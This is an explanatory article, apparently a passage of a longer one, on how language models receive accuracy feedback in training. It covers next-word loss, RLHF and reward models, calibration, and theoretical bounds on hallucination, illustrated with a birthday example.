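# Accuracy feedback and error correction in language model training

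## How a language model learns that it was wrong

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the program calculates a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers stored in the program, usually billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers. They normally stay fixed afterward, so the model answers every question with the same weights.

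To adjust a model, developers first need a measure of how good its output was. A signal is any quantity they compute from the model's output and then use to change the model. Common signals come from the next word in an existing text, example answers, people's ratings, automatic checks, scoring rules for stated confidence, and users' reactions after release. Each signal reflects the truth only indirectly, through the text, rating or other standard that the output is compared with.

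This matters most for hallucinations, which OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the explainer, describes a test from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI and the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Few texts are likely to mention his birthday. In three attempts the model output 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

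Some researchers use the narrower term "confabulation" for this pattern. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to arbitrary answers that change when the question is repeated. Later models also make up answers. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for, and each model made up a different answer (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

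### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. OpenAI points out that nobody labels the sentences true or false. A false birthday on a web page therefore changes the weights in the same way as a true one.

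Pretraining takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and the intermediate versions. The larger model has 32 billion weights. Its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Two short stages on selected text followed, one rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the other in long documents. Everything after that, which developers call post-training, took about nine days.

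A pretrained model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3, a model with post-training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

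The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on good answers that people or other models have written to a large set of questions. Lambert explains that the measure of error is still next-token prediction, now on text that consists only of questions and answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of a small OLMo 2 model, measured error only on the tokens of the answer. Training therefore compares the model's predictions with one particular answer, token by token, and again changes the weights. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) describes this stage as teaching form. Supervised fine-tuning seems a poor way to add facts. Kalai and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination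 and later raised it.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own answer and receives a number for it, called the reward. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. It earns one point only when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and over many trials the choices that earned points become more frequent. For a language model, the situation is a question and the action is usually a complete answer. Training then adjusts the weights "to make high-scoring responses more probable", as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts it. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training for reward without one can damage other abilities.

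The reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers. With verifiable rewards, a program scores each answer, for instance by comparing it with a stored solution or by running tests on code. Olmo 3's training included a stage with verifiable rewards but no RLHF. Before that stage, its developers used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights using pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. They built the pairs from the answers of stronger and weaker models, not from people's choices.

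A reward carries much less information than an example answer, because it only scores the model's own date and doesn't supply the right one. In the OLMo 2 rerun, the model produced a group of answers to each question, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the others in its group. Suppose a model makes eight guesses at Kalai's birthday and gets 10 points for the right date and 0 for a wrong one. If one guess is right, the group's average is 1.25, so the right answer is 8.75 points above average and each wrong one is 1.25 below. The weights then shift towards the right answer. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average of zero, and the model gets no direction for improvement. If the model guesses at random among 365 dates, this happens about 98% of the time. Verma lists a reward stuck at zero among the common failures of such training, and names the variation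 within the group as one of the first things to check.

After the last round of training, the developer releases the model and its weights stop changing. From then on, only user reactions and tests provide feedback on its answers. Developers may use those reactions to train a later version. Test scores also influence which version developers release, and Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue that this selection shapes models in much the same way as training does.

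### Four properties of an answer

An answer can be likely as text, approved by a reader, accepted by a checker, or true. People tend to confuse these four properties, but the birthday question shows how they differ.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" to argue that a pretrained model should spell correctly but may still fabricate the date if its training text never gave it. A date normally comes next. "15 June" is wrong, but it fits the sentence as well as the correct date does, and so do 363 other wrong dates. Without the fact in its training data, a model has no way to tell which date is right.

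Suppose a rater who doesn't know Kalai's birthday sees two answers. One gives 15 June and adds a friendly sentence about his research. The other is "I don't know his birthday." The rater can't tell from the screen that the date is wrong. Some raters will prefer the candid answer, particularly if instructed to, but many may well choose the one that looks more helpful. The training data includes only the choice. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective" and describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. It can still improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which an informed rater has some chance of recognizing, unlike an error about an obscure birthday.

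The reliability of an automatic check depends on what the program tests. The original question asked for the date as two digits for the day and two for the month. A program that tests only this format accepts all three of DeepSeek-V3's wrong dates and rejects "in autumn", which is true. A program that compares answers with the correct date on file rejects the three wrong dates. But if the file contains the birthday of another Adam Kalai by mistake, the program rewards that error every time. Even with the correct date on file, a blind guess passes about once in 365 tries, and "I don't know" never passes unless the scoring allows for it.

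Some answers are much easier for a program to check. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A very short program can work out the right answer, 1, from the question alone. To check a birthday, a program needs a record of the date, and the record has to be right.

An answer about Kalai's birthday is true if it gives the day he was born, whatever happened in training. He could spot the errors because he knew the date. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) builds a test on this advantage by comparing the output of 29 models with Monperrus's own biography. Hardly any raters know such facts about a person's private life, and hardly any answer keys include them. The people who do know them seldom take part in training.

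### Weights and context

If Kalai replies to the model, "That is wrong, my birthday is in autumn," the next answer will probably contain an apology and an autumn date, quite possibly another invented one. His correction is now part of the context, which is the text the model reads while it answers. The model's weights have not changed, although it may look as if the model has learned something.

This is why most deployed models don't retain such corrections. When Kalai opens a new conversation, the old text is no longer in the context, so the same question can produce 3 July again. Other users don't benefit from his correction either. Some products have a memory feature, which stores a note such as "the user's birthday is in autumn" and inserts it into the context of that user's later conversations. That helps Kalai, but it doesn't change the weights and normally doesn't help other people.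 Web search also works through the context. The product finds a page and adds its text to the context, so the answer can be right even though the weights don't contain the date.

Text in the context may be false. If a user had wrongly corrected the date to 12 March, the model could have repeated the error just as easily, and a memory feature could have stored it.

Before a correction can change the weights of the model people use, the developer has to collect the conversation, decide whether the user was right, turn the exchange into training data, train again and release the new version. The correction is then one example in a very large set. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used around a million example answers in the first stage of post-training alone. It is uncertain whether one more example would change the answer about Kalai, and the only way to find out would be to ask the new version.

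### Averages and single cases

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a calibrated forecaster can still know little about any one day. Similarly, a model that gave every date in the year the same probability of being Kalai's birthday would be perfectly calibrated, yet any date it picked would almost certainly be wrong. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes pretrained models as calibrated and unable to tell fact from fiction.

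Developers can also use a model's stated confidence as a training signal. They ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, and score the percentage by whether the answer was right. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns. If the correct date isn't 15 June, an answer of "15 June, 95% sure" scores worse than "15 June, 1% sure".

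Most improvement in language models is aggregate correction, a change that lowers errors on average over many cases without addressing any particular one. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 produced significantly fewer hallucinations but still produced some. A reader who had received a false birthday from an earlier model could infer that such errors were now less common, but not whether GPT-5 would give the correct date for that birthday.

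When a doctor misreads a scan, her hospital can retrain its staff to make such errors rarer, and this too is aggregate correction. But the patient can also ask for a review of his own case. A colleague re-examines the scan, the doctor explains how she reached her judgment, and the hospital corrects the record and may owe him compensation. Case-specific accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain, correct or compensate for one particular error in this way. Better average performance doesn't fulfill that duty, because it leaves the patient's record wrong. A language model has no such duty, so any duty has to rest with people or organizations. If a user asks the model to explain a wrong date, the explanation is just more output and may itself be false.

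### The signals side by side

The table shows where each signal can affect the weights. The last column uses Kalai's birthday as a test case.

| Signal | Source | Comparison | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Existing text | The model's probabilities against the token that actually follows | Pretraining, at every token | Whether the text is true; a birthday that the text never mentions |
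| Example answer | People or other models who write answers | The model's probabilities against the example, token by token | Usually the first step of post-training | Errors in the example; questions that no example covers |
| Human rating | Raters, often through a reward model | One answer against another, by preference | Post-training, after a complete answer | A false date that the rater has no means of recognizing |
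| Automatic check | A program with a rule, a test or a stored answer | The output against that rule, test or answer | Post-training, after a complete answer | Anything outside the check; a wrong date in the stored answers |
| Scoring rule for confidence | A stated probability and a record of the right answer | The probability against whether the answer was right | In training or testing, once the right answer is available | What the right date is; a mistake in the record |
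| User reaction | People who use the released model | The answer against what the user wanted, believed or knew | After release; it affects weights only if the developer trains on it | Errors that users don't notice or report |

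## Next-word prediction rewards likely text

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. The standard choice is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. If the model gave that token a probability of 100%, the loss for that token is 0. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.61. The calculation does not take into account whether the text is true.

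### A date that is wrong 30% of the time

Suppose the text used for pretraining, called the corpus, mentions a politician's birthday many times. The true date, 12 May, appears in 70% of the mentions. The other 30% give 21 May, because somebody once swapped the digits and others copied the mistake. This example treats each date as a single token to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose 70% of the pages in a corpus correctly give a politician's birthday as 12 May and 30% wrongly give it as 21 May. A model that matches the corpus assigns 70% to 12 May and 30% to 21 May, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61 nats. A second model assigns 99% to the correct date and 1% to the wrong one. Its loss is 0.01 nats on each correct page and 4.61 on each wrong page, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.39 nats. The second model's loss is more than twice as high, even though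 it is a much better source for the birthday.

A 70/30 split gives the lowest expected loss. Any model's expected loss equals the loss of the matching model plus a penalty, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. This makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule for predicting which date comes next in the text. The loss doesn't measure how accurately the model predicts when the politician was born, for which the right forecast is 100/0.

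The adjustments during training also move the model toward 70%. Let q be the model's probability for 12 May. In a standard model, each mention of 12 May raises that date's score in proportion to 1 − q, and each mention of 21 May lowers it in proportion to q. The average change is proportional to 0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q, or 0.7 − q, which is zero when q is 70%. A model that started at 99% would therefore drift down toward 70%.

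The answers users see also depend on how the program picks tokens. If it draws them at random in proportion to their probabilities, 30% of the answers are wrong. If it always picks the most probable token, every answer is right, but this rule also gives a wrong answer every time on any point where most of the corpus is wrong.

### Repetition and single mentions

Next-word prediction corrects an error when the correct version is more common in the training text. If a thousand pages give Einstein's birthday and ten of them misprint it, a model that matches those frequencies puts only 1% of its probability on the misprints. For the same reason, the model can favor a popular misconception over the truth.

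If a person's birthday appears on only one page in the training data and that page misprints it, no other page can counter the error. Even if the date is correct, one page makes only a small adjustment to the model during a modern pretraining run on trillions of tokens, and that may not be enough for the model to reproduce the date later. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models answer questions more accurately when the pretraining corpus contains more relevant documents.

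Many birthdays are even harder to predict correctly because they never appear in the corpus. Learning theory provides a way to estimate how often a model will make up a birthday in such cases.

### From writing texts to judging them

The theory began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). One of its examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a particular place. For a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna". But if a model writes whole sentences of this kind by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because the possible combinations of person, food, time and place far outnumber the lunches people actually ate.

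In a 2025 preprint and a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier analysis to include text written in response to a question and answers such as "I don't know". They treat the corpus as a random sample from a much larger stream of text in which every statement is true. They then relate the task of writing a text to the task of judging whether a text is valid. (Theorems 1, 2 and 3 of the *Nature* article are Corollary 1, Theorem 1 and Theorem 2 of the preprint.)

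In the judging task, every plausible text of some kind is either valid or an error. Half the test items come from the stream, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors chosen at random. The judge must decide whether each item is valid. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text whose probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejects any other.

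Theorem 1 turns the share of wrong judgments into a minimum for the share of errors in what the model writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the stream.

The factor of two arises because errors fill only half of the test. With 364 possible errors, each one makes up 1/728 of the test. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, so the model writes each accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

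The judge can also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 40% of the stream, and therefore 20% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must also put 40% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold gets at most 1/364, so very little of that 40% can go to valid texts and nearly all of it goes to errors. This is again about twice the misclassification rate.

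Kalai's birthday, absent from the training data, shows how close the theorem's minimum error rate can be to the actual rate. The model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

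Pretraining should make δ small because it reduces cross-entropy loss, and if δ isn't zero, a small change to the model's probabilities would lower that loss further. The change multiplies the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by the same factor, slightly more or less than 1, then rescales all probabilities so that the total stays at 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this change is equal in size to δ. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make the change. A small δ is also only a weak form of calibration, since it is checked at a single threshold.

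Theorem 2 extends the result to questions. The threshold and the ratio now depend on the number of answers to each question, and the ratio compares the largest number of valid answers to any question with the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

### Facts seen exactly once

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help the model predict another. Its central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the corpus.

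Facts seen once can be used to predict errors on facts never seen, through an estimate due to Alan Turing. Suppose the corpus contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it belongs to this group and that the remaining statements don't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source will therefore concern a new person about 20% of the time.

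The training data doesn't help with a person who never appears in it. Because the model's output can't depend on an answer it never saw, the proof in Kalai and colleagues' supplement treats that person's true birthday as if it were chosen at random after training ended. Whatever the judge accepts or rejects, it then does no better than chance on that person, with an expected misclassification rate of one half. Doubling this gives an error rate of nearly 100% on unseen people, who make up about 20% of the stream. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

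The errors in the theorem fall on people whose birthday the model has never seen, not on those whose birthday it has seen once. The supplement constructs a calibrated learner that reproduces every date it has seen in training, even once, guesses evenly among the possible dates for everyone else, and says "I don't know" as often as the stream does. Its error rate is very close to the singleton rate, so no proof could raise the minimum much further. Real models probably do worse than this learner on once-mentioned dates, since they often fail to retain something they have seen only once.

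The full statement holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random draw of facts and training data:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is about 12 points with a million examples, so even with perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only at least about 8%. With a billion examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%. Treating the singleton rate as the minimum error rate is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

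### How far the premises hold

Every real corpus contains errors. Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free one to show that hallucination would occur even then, and they expect higher error rates with realistic data. That seems right for cases like the politician's birthday. The corpus mentions the date many times, so its singleton rate is zero and Theorem 3 sets no minimum error rate for it, but the model that matches the corpus still gives the wrong date 30% of the time. Cleaning the corpus would fix the politician's date, but it wouldn't help with a birthday that no page contains.

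The theory also uses "true" in a weak sense. Working with the 2023 version, Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that it treats any statement the source of the text can produce as a fact. If the source is Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

The second premise, that facts are arbitrary, fits birthdays well, except in cases such as twins, where one birthday follows from the other. It fits many other facts poorly. Arithmetic follows rules, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on it. What people eat for lunch is partly predictable because some people eat the same thing every day, and a model that learns such habits will make fewer errors than the bound for arbitrary facts suggests. How much of what people ask about is arbitrary remains an open question that the theory can't settle.

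The third premise is that wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. When the answer is a day of the year, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer and one right one, so the ratio in Theorem 1 equals 1 and the minimum drops to zero. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions without that term. The premise is reasonable for names, dates, titles and numbers, where invented answers are also hardest for readers to spot.

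### Why invented references don't fit

Made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, and the once-seen result doesn't explain them. Academics advertise their work, so a typical article is listed on the author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, on a publication server, in announcements of talks and in the reference lists of other articles. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, and the bound gives little reason to expect errors. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three models in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

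The paper suggests a different cause, a poor model. In learning theory this means either that no setting of the weights could represent the facts well, or that training didn't find a good setting. The simplest example is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it can't distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

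In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, as described earlier, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. The two models probably had similar training data, which suggests that the error came from the model rather than the data. Similarly, a database of titles compiled from the same training data would retrieve references reliably, whereas a network has to store them in weights that also hold everything else it learned.

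Several studies broadly support this explanation. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to recommend computer science papers and found that its references were more accurate for more highly cited papers. Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the bibliographic details almost word for word. The lower accuracy for much less cited papers suggests that a fact must appear more than two or three times in the training data before a model reproduces it reliably. However, the test covered only one model in one field, and its fixed output format left no room for "I don't know", which probably increased the number of fabrications. Citation counts are only a proxy for mentions in the training data, although *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) confirmed that they correlate with Google search hits and with how often a title occurs in a large text corpus.

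Model size also affects recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a combination of the number of weights and how well the training data covered the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families. A larger model would reduce errors caused by a shortage of storage, but not those caused by a statistical gap in the data.

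A theoretical result makes the storage explanation more plausible. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model with limited memory that has been ideally trained on perfect data containing every fact. They prove that giving high confidence to some false claims along with the true ones uses the memory more efficiently than forgetting facts or abstaining. The setting is idealized, but the result shows that confident errors can arise even when the data is complete.

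The two causes need different fixes. A larger model or a lookup in a publication database could correct an invented reference, but neither would supply a birthday that nobody has published.

### Experiments on the bound

The main test comes from Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in a journal in February 2026. Once-seen facts in a commercial model's training data are hard to count, so the researchers built their own training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records from IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers controlled the share of once-seen facts by changing how often records repeated.

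As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This confirms the direction of the effect, but not that a 20% share means a 20% hallucination rate, since the observed rate was about half the share. The bound can still hold, because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share. Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a guide and didn't try to verify it exactly. They found that the precise relationship varied with the model's type and size and with the data.

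They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data.

If calibration forces errors, making a model less calibrated should reduce them. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The original data had a singleton rate of about 28%. Miscalibration (δ) rose, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

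The effect of repetition depended on its timing, for reasons that remain unclear. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Combining early and late repetition helped none of the models.

The 40% reduction is also narrower than it sounds, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the model wrote without being asked a question. They explain the reduction by suggesting that repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it writes about those more often and about facts it hardly knows less often. A model asked for a particular person's birthday can't switch to a fact it knows better. They also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts everywhere.

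Kalai and colleagues write that the study largely corroborates the relationship. It is the best evidence so far, but it used small models and artificial data. It also isn't fully independent, because the journal's two listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala. Nobody seems to have tested the bound on a large model's pretraining.

### Escaping the bound by abstaining

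The claim in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions with correct answers, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Such a system avoids the minimum error rate because its δ is large. For example, if a stream of text always gives a date after "was born on" and a model always says "I don't know", the model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears there in the stream. Its δ is then 1, the highest possible value, and the minimum error rate falls to zero. The model is no longer calibrated in this sense, because its probabilities don't match the text, though its stated confidence may still be sensible. The paper draws the same conclusion about released models, which shouldn't hallucinate and so should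 be poorly calibrated as predictors of text.

Das and Srivastava found that, in the 2023 framework, giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and show that a model with innovation will, with high probability, also hallucinate. More training data can't eliminate the errors as long as innovation remains. Only a model that never goes beyond its training statements avoids them entirely, and hardly anyone wants a model that can't write a new sentence. The question-and-answer system is such a model if "I don't know" is among its training statements. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it applies to statements about unseen birthdays, and much less to new sentences that follow from what the model has already learned.

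Cross-entropy gives a model no incentive to abstain when the training text states an answer. Suppose the text gives a birthday the model has never seen. If the model has spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 5.9 nats. If it has put 99% on "I don't know" and spread the remaining 1% over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. Adding text that admits not knowing doesn't solve this, because a calibrated model then abstains as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time. Post-training can reward abstention, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy tests reward guessing at that stage too.

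## Human ratings measure approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person who compares two answers can prefer "I don't know his birthday" to an invented date. Next-word prediction doesn't use such judgments. Whether RLHF makes a model more accurate depends on how often raters can tell a true answer from a false one.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the method. OpenAI researchers started with the pretrained model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked model-written answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, because four ranked answers contain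 six pairs and nine contain 36.

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, but a pair only records that somebody liked one answer better than another. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the two. It gives each answer a score, in this case the reward, and calculates from two scores how likely a rater is to prefer answer A to answer B:

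probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be calculated from the probability, since it is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A.

Suppose raters compare two answers about Kalai's birthday. One gives a wrong date in a fluent, friendly paragraph, and the other is correct but hedged: "I believe it's in autumn, though I'm not certain of the day." If raters prefer the wrong answer in 60% of such pairs, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

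A reward model learns these numbers from the pairs. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single score for an answer. Its loss is cross-entropy again, with the rater's choice in place of the next token, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of raters choosing each answer matches the real share. A well-trained reward model therefore scores the two answers 0.41 apart, which correctly predicts how often raters will choose each one.

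The gap doesn't show why raters split 60 to 40. They may all have been nearly indifferent. Or 20% may have known the birthday and always chosen the right answer, while the other 80% went by style and chose the fluent answer three times out of four. Both cases produce the same reward, although in the second some raters had noticed the error.

### Training against the reward model

The last step trains the language model on new prompts, using the reward model's scores for its answers as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, and the reward model replaced human raters in scoring the new answers. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. If training changes the language model too much, it may produce text that scores well but that no rater would like.

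Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. Training tries to maximize:

average reward − penalty weight × drift

Drift is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the model now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the fluent wrong answer and the hedged right one, and the penalty weight is 0.2. Only the gap between rewards matters, so we can set the fluent answer's reward to 0.41 and the hedged one's to 0. If the model stays at 50/50, the total, which is the average reward minus the penalty, is 0.20. If it always gives the fluent answer, the reward is 0.41 and the penalty is 0.14, so the total is 0.27. The total is highest, at 0.29, when the model gives the wrong answer about 88% of the time.

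The general solution is:

new odds = starting odds × e^(gap ÷ penalty weight)

Dividing by 0.2 is the same as multiplying by 5, so the raters' odds of 1.5 are raised to the fifth power, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%. Pretraining on text with a 60/40 split would have left the model at 60/40, but RLHF turns the same split into 88/12, which is one way it can damage calibration.

A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' preference further. At a weight of 1, the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, but at a weight of 0.1 it does so 98% of the time. Even a model that gave the right answer 80% of the time before training would give the wrong one about 65% of the time after training at a weight of 0.2.

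These figures describe the ideal end point of training on one question, which real training only approximates. A reward model learns from many questions at once, and what it learns from some carries over to others. If raters reward fluency where they can't check the facts, the language model may become more fluent and less accurate on questions that nobody rated. But a preference for true answers can also spread from questions that raters can check. Direct preference optimization, which the Olmo 3 developers used, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula and a similar penalty, so it can have either effect.

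### What ratings improved

InstructGPT is good evidence that human ratings can make a model more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues looked at tasks such as summarizing a text, where the answer should contain only information from the text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. Errors in these tasks are relatively easy for raters to catch because they can compare the answer with the text.

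The gain on general knowledge is harder to judge. The researchers measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section, however, describes the improvements as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The results were clearer when the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain. InstructGPT then leaned towards truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often stated a falsehood with confidence. So training on ratings made the model better at abstaining, at least when it was told to.

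People also scored both of these tests. If training had made made-up claims harder to notice, part of the drop from 41% to 21% would come from scorers missing them. This is probably a minor problem for summaries, which a careful reader can check line by line, and a larger one for questions whose answers the reader doesn't know.

Raters liked InstructGPT even more than its accuracy would suggest. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Fine-tuning the largest version with RLHF also took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. These results help explain why developers adopted the method, but raters can prefer an answer for its tone, its length or its obedience to instructions as well as its truth. The contractors had instructions to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and to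 put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

Ratings also introduced errors. When asked what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and density. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The reward model may have learned to score hedging highly regardless of the question's difficulty. When asked why it's important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and mentioned what "some experts" believe. The researchers attributed this to a lack of training prompts with false premises.

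RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing next-word prediction on pretraining text into the RLHF stage reversed much of the drop and worked better than strengthening the drift penalty.

### How far raters agree

The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high and note that researchers on an earlier project agreed with each other about 73% of the time when comparing summaries.

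Two raters choosing at random would agree on a pair 50% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, an agreement rate of 72.6% would mean that about 84% of raters sided with the majority on each one. But some pairs are more contested than others. On the pair about Kalai's birthday, which split raters 60/40, two raters would agree only 52% of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by a single contractor, so the data doesn't show how contested most pairs were.

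This noise carried over into the reward models. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted those four groups' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. The small difference suggests that the models had learned something general about what such people like, rather than the quirks of a few individuals.

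High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. Raters who share a misconception can agree on the wrong answer, and raters who don't know someone's birthday may agree that the more confident reply is better. To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need tasks whose answers they already know but the raters have to work out.

### An experiment that separated approval from correctness

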